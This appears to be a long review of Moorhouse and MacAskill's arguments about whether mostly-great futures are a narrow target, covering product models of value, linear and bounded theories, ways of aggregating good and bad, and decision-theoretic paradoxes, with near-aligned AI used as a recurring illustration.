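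The value at the 99.9th percentile, which they use here to represent the best feasible future, is about 0.48, and about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half of that. If the best feasible future is instead at the 99.99th percentile, as in the definition they use elsewhere, its value is about 0.64, and only 0.6% of futures are worth at least half of it. Their illustrative threshold for a fussy theory is 1%, so the choice of percentile determines whether the five-factor model counts as fussy.

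A near-aligned AI would not choose its scores at random. Suppose instead that it scores exactly 0.95 on every factor.

| Number of factors | Value of the AI's future | Score needed on every factor for a value of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.966 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.993 |

The same degree of near-alignment gives a mostly great future if value has five factors and a nearly worthless one if it has a hundred. The table compares the AI with a perfect score of 1, which is reasonable if someone could plausibly aim at the best outcome and reach it. But the AI does far better than random futures that nobody steers. With twenty factors, it scores 0.36, while even the 99.99th percentile of the random futures is worth less than 0.001. Someone who believes the product model should therefore expect an imperfect AI to fall far short of the ideal and unguided history to do much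 worse.

### Testing the product model

The assumption that the factors are independent makes good futures much rarer. But a society that reasons carefully and listens to all sides would probably do better on most of the questions at once. At the extreme, a single cause could set all five factors to the same random score. Each factor would still average 0.5, but good futures would be much more common.

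| Five factors | Independent scores | One shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Median value | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| Value at the 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.995 |
| Share worth at least half of that | 1.5% | 13% |

With twenty factors, a shared cause raises the average value from about one in a million to about 0.05. Good reasoning or good institutions could therefore be worth much more than their effect on any single factor suggests. But factors can conflict. If protecting people's autonomy allows more suffering, for example, high scores on both autonomy and preventing suffering will be rarer than if the factors were independent.

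Whether a shared cause of errors raises the expected value of the AI's future depends on what its score of 0.95 means. If the AI gets every factor slightly wrong, scoring 0.95 on each, a future with twenty factors is worth 0.36 whether or not the errors share a cause. But if 0.95 is the chance of getting a factor exactly right, and a mistake reduces that factor's score to 0, the expected value is 0.36 when mistakes are independent and 0.95 when the AI gets either everything or nothing right. Anyone who calls an AI "95% aligned" would have to explain which of these they mean.

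The assumption that the factors multiply is harder to defend. If we averaged the scores instead, an AI with 0.95 on every factor would produce a future worth 0.95 whether there were five factors or a hundred. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that individual wealth roughly follows the pattern multiplication would produce, with people who do well on every contributing factor ending up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. But the way people become rich is weak evidence about how moral goods combine.

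Their comparison with individual wellbeing is more relevant. They suggest that someone who has everything except good mental health may have a life much closer to the median than to the best. But severe depression doesn't usually make a life worth almost nothing, as multiplying by a score near 0 would. Many flaws seem to reduce the value of the rest without eliminating it.

If failing completely on a factor only halves the value of the future, the average value with five random factors rises from 0.03 to 0.24, and the near-aligned AI with twenty factors achieves 0.60 rather than 0.36. With a hundred factors it still achieves only 0.08, so many flaws together can remove most of a future's value even if no single flaw does.

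The number of factors also depends partly on how we describe them. We could count wellbeing as one factor, or divide it into pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement and count four. If each of the four gets its own random score, the model predicts a much worse future, although nothing about the future has changed. The model shows convincingly that a high average score is compatible with a low value, but its percentages depend on choices that nobody has a good way to make.

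Moorhouse and MacAskill also explain why the best futures might seem closer than they are. People often believe that one more achievement would make their lives nearly perfect, then reach it and find that a lot is still missing. A society that reached its own idea of utopia might have the same experience. This gives some reason to distrust the feeling that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal, but the later disappointment could be just as unreliable, because people who get used to wonderful lives may underrate them.

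### Why linear views are fussy

On a linear view, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used well. The best-known example is total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside theories in which value grows faster than resources, because these would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner. They also set aside theories in which value grows without limit but more slowly than resources, because these share most of the problems of both linear and bounded views.

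About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, unless others would have used the rest extremely well. On a linear view, no improvement in its members' lives could make up for this.

The best future also depends on how the galaxies are used. On a linear view, each large region of space and time adds its own value, whatever happens elsewhere. Some arrangement of matter must then produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or a moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube.

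On linear theories, the value of a future is roughly the share of resources in use multiplied by how efficiently they produce value compared with the best arrangement. A civilisation that uses 90% of the resources at 50% of the best efficiency achieves 45% of the best possible value, so it narrowly fails to be mostly great. It cannot make up for the inefficiency, because there are no spare galaxies to use.

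A contented human society might never want to leave the solar system, so it would use too few resources. A sovereign AI with slightly wrong values might settle every galaxy it could reach, and the value of its future would then depend on how much value it got from each unit of resources. If its favourite arrangement produced 30% as much value as the best one, its future would be worth about 0.3 of the best possible future, billions of times more than a perfect society in one galaxy. If the arrangement had no value, neither would the future. On a linear view, a great deal therefore depends on how far ordinary or slightly mistaken uses of resources fall below the best.

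### How much better the best uses might be

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases are so far above the typical ones that they account for much of the total. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers are distributed this way, and they think the good that different health programmes do for the same money is too. If the value of possible uses of resources is also fat-tailed, a civilisation that does many good things without looking for the best one will achieve a small fraction of the possible value.

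The examples from economics and science are weak evidence for this. Cities grow and famous papers gain citations partly because success attracts more success, and nothing similar obviously applies to the worth of an experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think it likely that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value. That is plausible, but the argument depends on which uses a surviving civilisation would actually choose, and people don't choose at random.

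Evidence about experience is more relevant. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They also quote Dostoevsky, who made similar claims about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. They acknowledge that both men were probably exaggerating.

They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that people have such experiences often enough to matter. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 97 responses after removing 13 that seemed to come from bots or people who weren't answering seriously. They asked each person to recall their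 two most intense experiences of pleasure and of pain, and to estimate how many times more intense the first was than the second.

The median respondent rated their most intense experience as twice as intense as the next, for both pleasure and pain. Only about six more doublings would cover a hundredfold range. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who each remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, and the survey answers matched a fat-tailed distribution of intensity better than a bell curve.

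But the sample was small, and the answers depend on memory and on people's ability to put numbers on feelings. Respondents also scored their experiences from 0 to 10, and more than 85% of them gave scores that implied a smaller ratio than the one they stated. Perhaps the scale has too little room at the top, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest, or perhaps people say "twice as intense" loosely. For most respondents the hundredfold range is also an extrapolation, because the survey asked only about their most intense experiences, and the steps between milder ones may be smaller. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call their support for the hypothesis tentative and recommend a larger survey. An earlier essay, the Qualia Research Institute's *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, reaches a similar conclusion but adds little independent support, because Gómez-Emilsson belongs to that institute and the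 essay relies on what seems to be the same pilot study.

If experiences vary widely in intensity, some produce far more feeling per unit of energy than others, since a human brain uses roughly as much energy in ecstasy as in boredom. Minds designed for intense experience might far exceed the human range. But the survey covers only felt intensity, so it supports the argument mainly for people who think how a life feels is most of what matters. We know much less about whether the best friendships or works of art are hundreds of times better than good ones.

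Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if we merely suspect that the distribution is fat-tailed, our expectations should be fat-tailed too, a point they connect with the economist Martin Weitzman's work on catastrophic climate change. For example, if there is an 80% chance that the best use of resources is twice as good as a typical one, and a 20% chance that it is a thousand times as good, then in expectation it is about 200 times as good.

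This is a strong reason to care about finding the best use, but it doesn't show that a mostly-great future is unlikely. In the example, there is still an 80% chance that typical uses achieve half of the best possible value. Uncertainty about tails can make the expected loss enormous even when there is a good chance that the loss is small.

### Why a ceiling on the universe's value may not help

Someone who finds linear views too demanding could say that value has an upper limit. Once enough people are flourishing, each additional person would add less value, so a modest civilisation might achieve most of what is possible. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, the theory is still linear in practice.

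To see why, suppose that a universe containing an amount *x* of good things has a value of *x*/(*x* + *K*), where *K* is a constant. The value rises quickly at first, then levels off and never reaches 1. Let *B* be the amount of good that exists elsewhere whatever humanity does, and *H* the most that humanity could add. If humanity adds only a share *s* of *H*, the fraction of its achievable value that it gets is

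*s*(1 + *r*)/(1 + *sr*), where *r* = *H*/(*B* + *K*).

If the universe is otherwise empty and the ceiling is low, with *r* = 99, humanity gets half of its achievable value from 1% of its resources, so a small, happy civilisation is mostly great. If the rest of the universe already contains about as much good as humanity could add, *r* is at most 1, and 1% of the resources gives no more than 2% of the value. If it contains a thousand times what humanity could add, 1% of the resources gives almost exactly 1% of the value. The curve still has a ceiling, but humanity can move the universe only a tiny distance along it, and a smooth curve is almost straight over so short a distance.

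Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove related results for several theories of population, given a large "background population" that exists whatever we choose. Average utilitarians, for example, judge a world by the average wellbeing of everyone in it, and a background population can lead them to favor creating many new people over helping existing ones. Suppose 10 billion people each have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or leave them as they are and create 100 billion new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. If nobody else exists, helping the existing people gives the higher average, but if there is also a background population of more than about 4.3 billion whose wellbeing averages 0, creating the new people does.

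Tarsney and Thomas prove that when the background population is large enough, average utilitarians rank options as critical-level theorists do, with the critical level equal to the background population's average wellbeing. The same is true of variable-value theories, on which each additional life adds less value as the population grows. The background size required depends on the options, and there is no general figure for variable-value theories.

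Tarsney and Thomas estimate the background from the history of life on Earth. If only mammals count, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. If all vertebrates count, about 5 × 10²⁰ have lived in the last 500 million years. Both numbers are far larger than the present human population, but Tarsney and Thomas cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread among the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each. Even the vertebrate total is a tiny fraction of that, so it cannot make the curve close to linear over the whole range from a small future to the best one.

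The argument against easygoing views therefore relies on other civilisations existing. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on leading theories, the universe is much larger than the part we can observe, so it very likely contains vast numbers of other civilisations. If so, the curve is nearly straight even for a civilisation that fills billions of galaxies. If we are alone, the curve may not be nearly straight, and a bounded theory could be easygoing. If the universe contains an infinite amount of good, its value is already at the ceiling whatever humanity does, and the scale from extinction to the best feasible future no longer measures anything.

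Relying on other civilisations also makes the critical level impossible to know. If the background consists mainly of small animals with short lives, Tarsney and Thomas expect its average wellbeing to be close to 0, and average and variable-value theories would then resemble the total view. If it consists mainly of advanced aliens, the average could be very high or very low. If that average were higher than the average in common-sense utopia, adding a hundred billion wonderfully happy people would make the universe slightly worse on these theories, even though the ceiling was supposed to make good futures easier to reach.

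The obvious response is to ignore distant aliens and dead animals and judge only the part of the universe that one's choices can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the appealing idea of making the world as a whole better. This approach can also make people with identical values work against each other.

In their example, two average utilitarians act one after the other, and each counts only the people who live from the time of their own choice onwards. The earlier one can create a person with a wellbeing of 0, who will be gone when the later one chooses, or a person with a wellbeing of −1, who will still be there. The later one can then create one person at 6 or three people at 5. The earlier one creates the person at −1, because that person's presence leads the later one to create three people instead of one. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three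 at 5 to this outcome.

A narrower remedy, the difference-making view, puts the ceiling on the value humanity adds to the universe, so the number of aliens doesn't affect how quickly the curve levels off. A bounded theory has to take some such form to be easygoing in a universe full of other civilisations.

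## The case that many good futures are nearly as good as the best

Someone who thinks common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future would expect a near-aligned AI to lose much less value than the arguments so far suggest. In this utopia, as Moorhouse and MacAskill describe it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere as they choose, and they are all wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, the Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

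The easygoing view draws on the liberal idea that it matters most for people to live the lives they want. If so, designers wouldn't have to teach an AI whether pleasure, knowledge or friendship makes a life go well, because different people could pursue each of them. An AI that kept people safe, free and rich would be good enough, even if its own idea of a good life was slightly wrong.

Easygoing liberals can also reply that some of the losses in the previous section happen to nobody. If a hundred billion happy people leave the other galaxies empty, no one is deprived of anything. This reply doesn't excuse every mistake, since digital minds that a society mistreats are victims. It also implies that a painless extinction would be bad only for the people alive at the time, because people who never exist lose nothing. Most people who worry about extinction think it would be far worse than that.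 A more moderate liberal could say that extra lives make the world better, but by less and less once many billions of people are flourishing.

### Why linear views seem fanatical

The best argument for this moderate position is that few people can accept what the linear view implies. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. MacAskill puts the number of stars within reach at about 10²², so on a linear view a utopia around one star is worth at most about 10⁻²² of the best possible future, even if it uses that star as well as possible. The gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵, at least a hundred million billion times as much.

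Someone with a linear view can still think it wrong to give up a certain utopia for a tiny chance of a grand future. But Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that it seems wrong even to regard that chance as so much more valuable than the utopia.

Rejecting this gamble implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than about 0.00001. That is far below the 0.5 required for a mostly-great future, so the easygoing view needs a separate argument.

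### How a ceiling makes mistakes less costly

Linear views seem fanatical because they put no limit on how much better a larger future can be. A natural remedy is to cap value, but the cap must apply to the value humanity adds to the universe if it is to make any practical difference. We can see how much this would help using the curve *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the amount of good humanity adds. The value is 0 when humanity adds no good, rises quickly at first and never quite reaches 1.

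If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on a scale with an upper bound of 1, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration of bounded theories, then twice as much good is worth 0.96 and three times as much is worth 0.992. A future with a few times as much good as common-sense utopia would therefore achieve nearly all the possible value.

This makes some very flawed AIs look harmless. An AI that gave humans a single star system to live well in and filled all the others with lifeless junk would achieve a future worth 0.8. An AI that settled every star but created only a billionth as much value around each one as common-sense utopia has would add as much good as ten trillion such utopias. Its future would be worth almost exactly 1, whereas on a linear view it would be worth at most a billionth.

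The ceiling helps less if an AI never expands beyond Earth. Suppose the AI that cares only about people on Earth looks after ten billion of them, and their lives are as good as those in common-sense utopia. It then achieves a tenth of that utopia's good, which is worth only 0.15 on this curve. If we lower the ceiling until ten billion people are worth 0.5, common-sense utopia rises to 0.999. An easygoing theorist therefore has to say how many flourishing people are enough, and a principled answer is hard to find.

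However, if an AI does settle space, it hardly matters how good common-sense utopia is. Even if common-sense utopia is worth only 0.00001, just enough to match the gamble above, about 69,000 such utopias would be worth 0.5 on the same kind of curve. That is a tiny share of 10²² stars, so an AI could waste almost all of them and still produce a mostly-great future. Someone could therefore think common-sense utopia a very poor result and still worry little about the mistakes of an AI that settles the galaxies. But if value rose in almost a straight line until most of the stars were in use, the theory would be nearly as demanding as a linear one.

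A ceiling on value also doesn't help if a future contains nothing good. If an AI's errors leave out consciousness, and consciousness is necessary for value, its future is worth 0 no matter how many stars it settles. With a ceiling, a future can be nearly as good as the best even if the AI creates fewer good things than it could, or creates them inefficiently, as long as it gets some things right.

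### Two ways to combine good and bad

The examples so far have left out suffering and other bad things, which can be included in two main ways. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the curve, giving *f*(goods − bads). Separate aggregation applies the curve to each and then subtracts, giving *f*(goods) − *f*(bads). For now, we can assume that joint aggregation treats goods and bads symmetrically, as separate aggregation does, so a future with three more units of bad than good is worth −*f*(3).

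Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad to one with 5 units of good and nothing bad. The curve gives these values.

| Future | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | *f*(9) = 0.9999 | *f*(10) − *f*(1) = 0.37 |
| 5 goods, no bads | *f*(5) = 0.993 | *f*(5) = 0.993 |

Joint aggregation favours the first future, because the bad cancels one of the ten goods and leaves nine. Under separate aggregation, the second future is much better. The first future's five extra goods add only 0.007, because five goods already bring a future close to the ceiling, while its single bad subtracts 0.63.

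Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation more natural, with good reason. Under joint aggregation, suffering matters less when people elsewhere are happier. With 20 units of good in the universe, one unit of bad reduces the value by less than four billionths. It is hard to believe that someone's torture barely matters because distant strangers are very happy.

### Why separate aggregation demands a nearly perfect universe

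Separate aggregation is extremely sensitive to bads. Once goods are plentiful enough to reach the ceiling, the value of the future is 1 − (1 − e^(−*b*)) = e^(−*b*), where *b* is the amount of bad. The future is therefore mostly great only if it contains less than about 0.69 units of bad, and near-best only if it contains less than about 0.11.

This allowance stays the same however large the civilisation is. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one that fills all 10²² stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things. Together, those bads are as bad as one common-sense utopia is good. On our curve, they reduce the future's value by 0.8, to only 0.2. The same fraction of the world's present wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

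Raising the ceiling does not solve the problem. Common-sense utopia is mostly great only if it contains at least 0.69 units of good, and a civilisation that has reached the ceiling is mostly great only if it contains no more than 0.69 units of bad. So anyone who accepts symmetrical separate aggregation and thinks common-sense utopia is mostly great must also think that a universe of settled galaxies can be mostly great only if all its suffering weighs no more than the good in that one utopia. If every star supported a hundred billion people, and a miserable life was as bad as a wonderful life is good, that universe could contain no more than about one miserable life for every 10²² people.

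Allowing for some suffering in the best feasible future barely relaxes the standard. If that future contained 5 units of bad, a future worth half as much could contain only about 5.7. A more promising defence is to count only lives that are bad overall, so that a toothache in a happy life doesn't count. A careful civilisation might have very few such lives, but it would still need to prevent them with a reliability that no human institution has approached, and an AI whose values were slightly wrong might not recognise them.

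Under separate aggregation, an AI that stays at home can also produce a better future than one that expands, which reverses the usual worry. Suppose two AIs run equally good societies, in which the bads amount to 0.1% of the goods. If one keeps its society to a single star, the future is worth about 0.8. If the other settles the universe, the goods and the bads both reach their ceilings and cancel out, so the future is worth 0. If the bads have no ceiling, the larger future is far worse than extinction.

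Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that bads have a ceiling, since doubling the size of a terrible future always makes it about twice as bad. A ceiling would also have unpleasant implications under separate aggregation. Suppose a universe contains 10 units of bad and no good, so its value is already close to −1. Adding a hundred billion billion more units of bad would then be worthwhile if it also produced a thousandth of a unit of good. But without a ceiling on bads, separate aggregation becomes even less tolerant of small amounts of suffering.

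### Scale tipping and the appeal of extinction

Joint aggregation avoids this fussiness, since a future with a lot of suffering can still be mostly great if it contains enough good. Here is how the two methods compare with a linear view, if common-sense utopia is again worth 0.8 and bads have a ceiling like that of goods.

| Future | Linear view | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star, and lifeless junk elsewhere | 10⁻²² | 0.8 | 0.8 |
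| Every star settled at a billionth of that utopia's value, no bads | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1 |
| Utopias around every star, except that one in a billion is as bad as the others are good | Almost 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Utopias around 51% of stars, equally bad societies around 49% | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, nearly half of the universe is horrible, yet the future is still near-best under joint aggregation because the 2% of stars left after the goods offset the bads are more than enough to reach the ceiling. At this scale, the value depends almost entirely on whether the goods outweigh the bads.

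Moorhouse and MacAskill call this problem scale tipping. Suppose that, at small scales, some number *N* of goods balances one bad. A future with a million galaxies of bads and *N* million galaxies of goods is then exactly as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the whole future mostly great. It seems absurd that one star should make this difference when the galaxies full of joy and misery are unchanged.

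A future so close to an exact balance is extremely unlikely, as someone who accepts joint aggregation could point out. But that reply doesn't address the last row, where the balance is not close. An AI that was nearly aligned in most places and cruel in the others could score almost as highly as a perfectly aligned one. Few people drawn to common-sense utopia would want to accept that.

Under joint aggregation, if there is a limit to how bad a universe can be, people whose universe is already terrible may have reason to take wild risks. Suppose the limit is −1, and a universe with 10 more units of bad than good is worth almost that. A coin flip between making it unimaginably worse and bringing good and bad into exact balance would be worth about −0.5, so they should take it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this implausible, which is a reason to set no limit or a very distant one. But then a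 small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so joint aggregation can also favour extinction.

In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. A 99.98% chance of the best and a 0.02% chance of the worst would then have an expected value of about −1, so painless extinction would be better. On a linear view that puts the worst future at −1, extinction would be better only if the worst was more likely than the best. The figures are invented, but the pattern follows from limiting how good the future can be much more tightly than how bad it can be. They note that extinction would look less attractive if aliens were likely to settle our part of the universe instead and do worse with it.

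This should trouble easygoing liberals, whose view began as a way to feel relaxed about the future. If they avoid scale tipping by accepting separate aggregation without a lower limit, they still risk favouring extinction, and they must also give enormous weight to tiny amounts of suffering. It may be reasonable to care this much about avoiding the worst outcomes, but someone who does can't be easygoing about a near-aligned AI that might cause them.

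### The stochastic dominance objection

Any view that caps the value of humanity's contribution has a further problem, however it combines good and bad. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that people who are cautious about the difference they make can prefer options that are plainly worse for the world, in the sense of being stochastically dominated. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome at least that good, and for some level a higher chance.

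In their example, a coin flip determines how good the world will be if someone does nothing. The person can also choose option A or option B.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if the person does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World with A | 20 | 10 |
| World with B | 10 | 20 + *x* |
| Difference that A makes | 10 | 10 |
| Difference that B makes | 0 | 20 + *x* |

Options A and B each give an even chance of a world worth 10. Otherwise A leads to a world worth 20 and B to one worth slightly more, 20 + *x*, so B is better for the world. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B has an even chance of making none. Greaves and colleagues show that anyone who is risk-averse about the difference they make will prefer A when *x* is small enough.

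The conflict is sharper if value has a ceiling. Suppose we measure the difference each option makes in units of ten and apply the curve *f*. Option A is worth *f*(1), or 0.63. Option B has an even chance of being worth nothing and is otherwise worth less than 1, so its expected value is below 0.5. On this difference-making view, A is better even if *x* is a trillion.

The same caution can lead people who share a goal to a worse outcome. In another of their cases, two people each choose between a safe option, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky option, exactly one of them will save four lives. Each picks the safe option because it guarantees that they personally make a difference. Together they still save four lives, but they also do harm that they would have avoided by both choosing the risky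 option. Two civilisations in different parts of the universe could make the same mistake if each cared only about its own contribution.

Greaves and colleagues don't claim that such preferences are always immoral, only that they can't express pure benevolence, a concern for how good the world is. An easygoing theorist could accept this and say that they care about what becomes of humanity, not about the total value of the universe. Parents can care about how their own children's lives go without ranking whole worlds. But the scale from extinction to the best feasible future is supposed to measure what is impartially better. A theorist who gives this reply is using the scale to measure something else, and has to explain why that measure should guide choices that also affect everyone else in the universe.

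Others have tried to repair difference-making views. *Better difference-making views* suggests sorting the outcomes of each option before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcomes happen in the same circumstances. In the coin example, we would match the worst result of doing nothing with the worst result of each option, and the best with the best. A would then make a difference of 10 in both cases, and B would make a difference of 10 or 10 + *x*, so B would be better. The post also proposes not treating inaction as the special point of comparison. Under most versions of this second repair, whether one option is better than another can depend on whether a third is available. They might also support risky bets even more than maximising expected value does, which is awkward for people who wanted a ceiling to avoid such bets.

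### A paradox that makes every alternative costly

These objections are less damaging because linear views have comparable problems. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory of uncertain prospects has to accept something implausible. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

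Only three responses are possible. A reckless theory implies that, for any good outcome, a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better. A timid theory implies that one of the trades is not an improvement, because at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, is worth a tiny extra risk. The third response is to give up transitivity and hold that each trade is an improvement even though the last ticket is not better than the first.

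A linear view combined with maximising expected value is reckless, while a view with a ceiling is timid. If we apply the curve *f* to years of life, with one unit equal to a hundred years, the person accepts the first three trades, which gives them a 99.7% chance of living a thousand years, and refuses the fourth. This looks much more sensible than taking all 50,000 trades, but it means refusing a 0.1% risk in exchange for any number of years, even trillions.

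Beckstead and Thomas identify other problems with timidity. Suppose that ten billion happy years would bring a person very close to the ceiling. That person might then prefer an even chance of ten billion happy years to an even chance of 10⁸⁰, merely because the second option adds one second of misery if the coin lands the other way. Timid theories can also favour strange long shots. In a society that has been a utopia for as long as anyone knows, a modest benefit to everyone might add almost no value, because the society is already near the ceiling. It could then be better to help a few people in a way that works only if historians have invented the happy past, because in that case the society is further from the ceiling and the help adds more value.

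If the ceiling applies to everything that exists, the value of helping people here can depend heavily on what happened in remote galaxies long ago. Difference-making views avoid this dependence but violate stochastic dominance.

Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory must either violate an even more basic principle or rank some gamble above every one of its possible prizes. Someone who followed the theory would want to trade whatever prize they won for a new ticket. With a few weak assumptions, recklessness also implies that any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite payoff. A sovereign AI that accepted this might neglect billions of galaxies to pursue a far-fetched scheme for creating infinite value.

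Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right, because only a narrow group of views is easygoing and those views have serious problems. The problems are real, but the narrowness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of theories in a category depends on how we divide them up and is little guide to how likely each one is. Someone can reasonably give up stochastic dominance if they are less confident in it than they are that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a 1% chance of something grander. Linear theorists make a similar choice when they accept recklessness to keep the idea that each good life matters equally.

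### Views that reject the scale

Some people argue that we shouldn't assign the future a numerical value at all. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas by treating decision theory as a tool that breaks down when values are huge. On this view, if the theory leads to paradox, it isn't irrational to do without it, as humans did for almost all of their history.

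On this approach, we shouldn't trust the claim that common-sense utopia is worth 10⁻²², because it relies on comparing the utopia with gambles that almost certainly fail. But the main disagreement is whether the utopia is mostly great, which depends on how it compares with a 50/50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. People who reject decision theory for extreme cases can still make that comparison, and many of them would choose the utopia.

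Other people think that some futures are not comparable. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside without calling them unreasonable, and they would like to see more work on what follows if many futures are incomparable. Suppose someone thinks common-sense utopia is better than a 1% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise, worse than a 90% chance, and not comparable with anything in between. Its value is then a range from 0.01 to 0.9. If a nearly aligned AI produced this utopia, this person could say neither that it had lost almost everything nor that it had lost little. Incomparability therefore weakens the pessimistic case but doesn't establish the easygoing one.

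A satisficing view holds that a future is good enough once it meets a certain standard. This could mean that all futures above the standard are equally good, so many would be as good as the best. That is hard to believe, since one of those futures might be better than another for every single person. It could instead mean that nobody has a duty to aim higher than the standard. That is easier to accept, but it is a claim about what people ought to do, and a good-enough future could still be only 1% as good as the best.

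In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes something close to satisficing. A person might care about their own "neck of the woods" and need only that the rest of the future avoid things they find morally repugnant. They could be confident of getting this even if their values guided almost none of the future. Moorhouse thinks this position is coherent, though perhaps less tenable than it first appears. Its weak point is the condition about repugnant things. If a single atrocity anywhere violates that condition, the person faces the same problem as someone who aggregates separately, because settled galaxies offer an enormous number of places for one to happen. The condition is much easier to meet if only widespread atrocities violate it.

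Someone's idea of their own part of the future may also exclude AI successors. Moorhouse distinguishes people who think great futures must remain recognisably human from people who think they must be radically different from the present, perhaps run by different kinds of beings. The first group might consider an AI that preserved human life much as it is close to ideal, but find a future run by thoughtful AIs empty even if it contained nothing offensive. The second group might judge these futures the opposite way. Both groups could call themselves easygoing and still disagree completely about which near-aligned AI to accept.

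Moorhouse also warns that the scale can mislead people who accept it. A future worth 0.00001 sounds barren, but its joy, freedom and discovery could be real and far more plentiful than in all of history so far. On a linear view this doesn't raise the future's value, but it matters for how people should feel about an AI that produced it, because they could regret the loss and still be very glad to live there.

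A commenter in the same thread raised a more practical challenge in April 2026. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a mostly-great future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large and the ship navigates well. The commenter, who leans towards total utilitarianism and grants that most plausible theories are fussy, instead pictures society as a ship already drifting through a sea of better and worse regions. On this picture, the priority is to improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better regions. The ship will probably never reach the island, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are also pessimistic about reaching it, and a society that aims only for the island may end up somewhere bad.

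Moorhouse accepted part of this. We can ask how well life is going on the ship before it reaches the island or after it misses, and it is unclear whether possible futures divide neatly into success and failure. The value of a future might also depend on the route society took to get there, in which case linear views are wrong to treat each region of space and time as adding value independently. He hopes that aiming for great futures and making steady improvements would lead to similar choices in practice, since both, for example, give people reason to oppose concentrated power.

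Improving the world could also conflict with moving toward the best future. The commenter cites the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. A near-aligned AI might then make life much better for everyone while leading society away from the best future. How much would be lost depends partly on whether people can change course later. An AI that left them free to do so could be far better than one that locked in its own values, even if life under the two was equally good at first.

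## The case that reflection and trade can reach a narrow target

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) assumes that mostly-great futures are a narrow target and asks whether people might reach it anyway. It gives two examples of narrow targets that have been reached. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Natural selection has produced wings more than once, although only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for them.

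Moorhouse and MacAskill see two main ways to reach a narrow target. Most people with power might come to hold the right values and act on them, or a minority might do so and get most of what it wants by trading with everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill think general agreement is unlikely and put more hope in trade.

### Whether people already agree

For general agreement to be enough, people must want whatever is best, even if that turns out to be unexpected. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would still want exactly that after learning that something else mattered more, wants the good only *de re*. That person does good as long as helping the poor is best, but moral discoveries won't change what they do.

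A surprising number of people who read Moorhouse and MacAskill's drafts expected the stronger kind of agreement. Some thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future, because under good conditions the dictator would work out what was best and do it. If they are right, a sovereign AI with slightly wrong values would be much less worrying.

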